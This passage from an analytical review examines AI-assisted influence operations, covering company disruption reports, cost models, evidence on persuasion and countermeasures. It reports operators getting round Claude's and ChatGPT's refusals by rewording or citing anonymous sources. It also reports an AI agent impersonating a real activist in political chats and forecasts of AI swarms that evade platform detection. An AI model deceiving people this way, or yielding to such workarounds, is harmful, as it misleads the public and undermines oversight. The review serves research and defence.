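Publishing more did not reliably bring a larger audience. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and backed them with more than 250 commenting accounts, yet Anthropic found little sign of a real audience. In the Central African Republic, a real radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast the operation's content every day. According to an outside investigation, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station.

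That operation also used AI for personnel work, as Dark Clark did. Its operator had Claude draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a branch of the former Wagner organisation. Dark Clark's operators had asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, although OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to Politology.

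The ratings are not strictly comparable. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, though it said it had no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI defined the same category as including some signs of breakout to authentic audiences.

### Beyond the six tasks

Operators in these cases used language models for writing similar to most of what CSET tested in 2021. The clearest match is narrative reiteration. The Kenyan operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets that looked spontaneous. The same template also produced advertisements for shops. In a Russian operation connected with the Rybar Telegram channel, one prompt produced seven draft posts, and different X accounts published six of them, according to UNITED24 Media. If that was typical, the operators discarded very little,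 and selecting good output took far less work than it had with GPT-3.

LKM had Claude write very large numbers of longer articles, which GPT-3 had been weak at. Its prompts set exact lengths and asked for three or four internal links in every article. Some articles were original pieces written to fit an outlet's outlook (narrative elaboration), and others were biased rewrites of genuine news (narrative manipulation). LKM also had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

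CSET tested narrative seeding by asking GPT-3 for cryptic hints in the style of QAnon. The counterparts in real operations, Dark Clark's forged leaks and the Malaysian platform's fabricated intelligence dossiers, made specific allegations in an official-looking form. For narrative wedging, the Malaysian platform combined census data with millions of voter records and targeted tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

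None of these company reports measured persuasion, the sixth task. The network linked to the MEK most resembled the chatbot experiments. Its AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. It is unknown whether any of them changed their minds.

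Operators also used language models for other work, almost none of which CSET tested. The Malaysian platform's operators used Claude to build dashboards for about 1,000 fake accounts, with a warm-up period to make each one look real before it joined a campaign. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. This arrangement needed much less human attention than CSET's human-machine team.

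The models refused some requests, but operators sometimes worked around the refusals. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In Malaysia, the operators negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same system.

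### What company reports leave out

These cases cannot show how common AI is in influence operations, because the companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. When OpenAI was publishing its early cases, Josh Goldstein of CSET, who led the propaganda experiment, warned against reading too much into a single company report, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Generative influence*.

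The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI wants to build data centres in the United States, and its June report was about foreign opposition to them. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party, but added that OpenAI had not blamed American opposition to data centres on foreign propaganda. More generally, a company benefits from showing that it catches abusers and that they achieved little. The finding that they achieved little deserves some trust because investigators can check public posts for reactions, but what happened inside ChatGPT or Claude is harder to check.

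Each company sees only part of an operation. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image prompts to another company's model. ChatGPT users in a Russian campaign made videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). This matters especially for Dark Clark, whose operators may have created content with tools that OpenAI could not observe. A company can struggle to recognise misuse even on its own service. Translating a text or building a website may be innocent or part of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges.

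The largest gap concerns open-weight models. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off the user. OpenAI reported that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models, and could not explain why the two groups it caught in June had used an American service instead. Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore overrepresent operators who were willing to risk exposure or did not think about it.

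Evidence from outside the AI companies fills a little of this gap. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents suggest GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the research company Graphika, found that AI had helped campaigns produce more material, and faster. That agrees with what researchers found at DC Weekly, where they could count the articles themselves.

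## Does cheaper writing make disinformation campaigns more effective?

The worry in "Truth, Lies, and Automation" depends on four steps: language models make writing cheaper, operators then write more messages and try out more versions, more messages reach people, and more people change their minds. The evidence is strong for the first step and gets weaker with each one after it.

### What a post costs

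Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the cost of short social media posts. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts in that time, each post costs *w/L*. In a human-machine team, the same person prompts the model and reviews its drafts, working α times as fast as when writing. Each draft costs *w/(αL)* for the person's time, plus *c* for running the model. Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, so the cost of a usable post is the cost of a draft divided by *p*. The model saves money when

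(*w/(αL)* + *c*) ÷ *p* < *w/L*

Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. The same person can review 50 of the model's drafts an hour, which costs 10 cents a draft, and running the model adds 1 cent per draft.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Drafts per usable post | Cost per usable post (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 14 cents |
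| 50% | 2 | 22 cents |
| 25% | 4 | 44 cents |
| 20% | 5 | 55 cents |

In this example, using the model breaks even once 22% of its drafts are usable. Labour is almost all of the cost, so a cheaper model would hardly change that threshold.

Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and news reports about the IRA and a similar Russian group. Without such evidence on how fast propagandists review drafts, Musser assumed they review 2 to 10 times as fast as they write, based on studies of programmers who use AI. Across 10,000 random combinations of these figures, the average break-even point was 25% usable drafts, and 95% of the results lay between 12% and 51%.

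This largely answers the complaint that GPT-3 was too unreliable to be worth using. A tool that fails three times out of four can still save money if a person can spot the failures quickly. In the experiment with real propaganda, GPT-3's text made the intended point far more than a quarter of the time, although text that does so may still not be good enough for an operator to use.

If 75% of a language model's drafts are usable, an operator who posts 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of the cost of writing them, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. That volume is realistic, since by Musser's rough count, accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets by the end of 2021. But $3 million is not much to a government, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than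 writing the posts. The cost model also leaves out the quality of the writing, which may matter more to an operator whose staff write poor English.

Companies that sell access to a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that an operator needs half an hour to two hours of work to get around each closure. If the company catches fewer than one output in 1,000, the closures hardly affect the operator's costs. If 75% of the model's outputs are usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to make writing by hand cheaper again.

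That threshold applies only if the operator has no other model to use. If a good open-weight model is available, monitoring can never cost an operator more than switching would. Musser puts this limit below $250,000 over 10 million tweets if both models are usable more than half the time and the open-weight model is 90% as reliable. Musser also gives a figure of $740,000 for an open-weight model that is usable 70% of the time, against 75% for the monitored one. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because switching should be cheaper when the models are closer in reliability. Both are far below the $3 million the operator saves by using AI.

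Buchanan and colleagues considered whether China or Russia could train a model like GPT-3. Musser's figures suggest either country would have little reason to do so just for propaganda. Training one for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts, because an operator could instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model for around $600.

### Do operators write more?

Operators who can write more cheaply may save the money instead of publishing more. The news site DC Weekly more than doubled its output when it adopted AI, but social media accounts may be using it differently. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, concluded that they were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to post more. The company found the accounts with its own machine-learning models, so its conclusion may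 not hold for accounts that those models miss. Both findings make sense, though, since a news site can publish as much as it likes, while an account that posts constantly looks like a bot.

There is less evidence that operators test more versions of a message. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expected that expensive tactics such as testing messages across platforms would become cheaper. But legitimate political campaigns had the same opportunity in 2024 and made little use of it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite a review by a Democratic-aligned group which found that most campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails and managing events. Many staff did not know how to do more, and their organisations gave them little guidance.

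Musser points out that a government propaganda department has a reason to avoid labour-saving tools if it gains status from the size of its staff. Russian operations also made little use of faked video for years after the technology became available.

### Supply, demand and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, accept that AI will make misinformation easier to produce but expect this to have little effect on how much people consume. More supply matters only if people want more misinformation than they can find. They can already find plenty, usually for free, and much of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. This group has no special access to misinformation, but its members are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that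 fit their views. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

The authors add that people's attention is limited and AI does not increase it. A campaign still has to reach people, and the authors argue that this, rather than writing, is the bottleneck. AI can also improve reliable news. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, the authors estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

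This argument is strong for the public's overall news consumption but weaker for a campaign with a narrow aim, which could damage one politician or frighten one city without outweighing all reliable news. The authors also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. In 2023 they called the idea that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them "entirely speculative" and set it aside. By 2026 Anthropic had caught an AI agent posing as an Iranian activist and talking politics with his contacts, though on a small scale.

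A study of Russian stories about President Zelensky shows how much distribution matters. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described it to Dean Jackson in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The researchers followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases, such as a yacht and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track that story by counting the posts on X that contained both words. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of all X posts about Zelensky on average.

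The Russian operators achieved this by placing each story online and then using influencers to bring it to communities that wanted to believe it. Real users then spread it further. One short story was enough if the right people repeated it, which supports the sceptics' view that writing was not what limited these campaigns. But Linvill also argued that the campaign was trying to change what people talked about rather than what they believed, and that politicians may respond to what they think the public believes. This is a challenge to the sceptics' focus on persuasion. The 8% figure needs some care, because the researchers chose well-documented stories and a keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk them.

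Simon and Altay concede that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect on subjects with little other coverage, known as data voids. These gaps matter more when chatbots search the web. In a test reported in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The researchers chose thinly covered topics, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower.

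The problem extends beyond obscure subjects. In October 2026 a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. If an operator writes for the software that gathers text for chatbots, human attention no longer limits how many pages are worth publishing. This is an exception to the sceptics' argument, though neither source measured how many people believed the chatbots' answers.

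### Did the IRA change anyone's mind?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether the campaign that CSET used as its main comparison changed people's views. They surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again before the presidential election, and collected the posts from every Twitter account that these people followed. This let them check whether people whose timelines contained the agency's posts had changed their views.

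The posts could have reached an estimated 32 million Americans on Twitter. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many IRA posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

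Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, including tariffs on China and the border wall. Exposed people also did not come to see the two candidates as further apart. For voting, the best estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78, so a small effect in Trump's favour is possible. The interval applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller.

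The study is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts and could not tell which posts in a timeline a person had read. They also did not study Facebook, images or videos, or Russia's hacking of political targets. They suggest that the campaign's greatest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have made them trust elections less.

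Other research makes the result less surprising. An analysis of 40 field experiments, cited by Simon and Altay, found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Simon and Altay conclude that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

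The chatbot experiments do not contradict this, because their participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot. Simon and Altay argue that getting people into such conversations costs more than ordinary campaigning. But their review is from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### The replies to the sceptics

In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, including Musser and Katerina Sedova from the 2021 study, predicted that cheaper writing would attract new propagandists and help firms that sell influence. They thought chatbots would make personal, real-time conversations possible. They also expected campaigns to become harder to find, since investigators often catch them through copied and pasted text.

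The authors called their task "inherently speculative", but there is now evidence for much of this. Anthropic's cases include a French advertising agency and a lone marketer in Kenya, and DC Weekly's copying became harder to trace once AI reworded the text. These examples show that operations now work differently, but not that they change more minds. DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 report, still treats that as an open question in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

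*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the most direct reply to the argument about distribution. It describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone. The agents adjust to people's reactions and need little human oversight. If software can build up accounts, join communities and decide when to post, AI reduces the cost of distribution as well as writing.

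Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms could also persuade by making it look as if most people agree on something. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so thousands of apparently independent accounts could sway them even if no single post is convincing. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the IRA's failure to reach a wide audience to the limits of human operators, and expect AI agents to do better.

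This is a forecast, and the paper describes the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". Parts of it already exist. Russia used AI to create more than 1,000 fake American profiles, according to CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, and the leaked GoLaxy documents suggest similar plans in China. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in August 2025 that the speed and scale were unlike anything seen before, Axios reported. None of this shows that a swarm has attracted a large audience of real people. Agents can like and repost one another's messages, but they still need real people to follow them, and the IRA's posts reached most of their readers through retweets by ordinary users.

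### Countermeasures

Buchanan and colleagues advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure because nobody could reliably detect machine-written text. They were right about detection, since readers could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones and, as Musser notes, users can easily remove existing watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). Notes from the model left in published text, like those at DC Weekly, expose only careless operators.

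Goldstein and colleagues wrote in their 2023 report that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and a receptive audience. Open-weight models have made access much harder to block, so distribution is now the most practical target. For instance, Russia's bot farm relied on American domain names that the country's security service had bought in 2022, which put part of the operation within reach of US law. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X more recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts. That is more than half the number Lohn and Musser thought an operator would need to write 1% of Twitter's posts.

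Governments have only partly followed the advice. The US Justice Department has used sanctions and money-laundering laws against foreign bot operations, but The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes this as case-by-case enforcement that leaves most of the infrastructure untouched. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves, but covert operators will ignore that rule. Jackson also suggested that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

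Fake accounts may also become harder to find. Platforms usually look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, but AI agents can vary their wording and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to focus on coordination, partly because that avoids having to judge what is true. They propose constant monitoring with public audits, and stronger proof that a person is behind each account. Requiring such proof could exclude the millions of people who lack identity documents and expose dissidents who may need to stay anonymous. Platforms also have a financial reason to tolerate fake accounts, because these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

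The 2021 advice has a larger gap, because some of the most successful operations have relied on real people. The stories about Zelensky spread through influencers, and Dark Clark used apparently unwitting local staff. Removing fake accounts does little to stop either. It also does nothing to stop chatbots from repeating planted stories. For that problem, the Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list of state-run sites for models to exclude.

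It is hard to say which of these measures would work best. Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) warned that leaders often do not realise how little anyone knows about the effectiveness of the policies experts recommend. Even publicity has risks, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that exaggerated warnings about AI can make people trust accurate news less, and Eady and colleagues raised a similar concern about the IRA. Anyone who exposes an operation should therefore also report how many people it reached.
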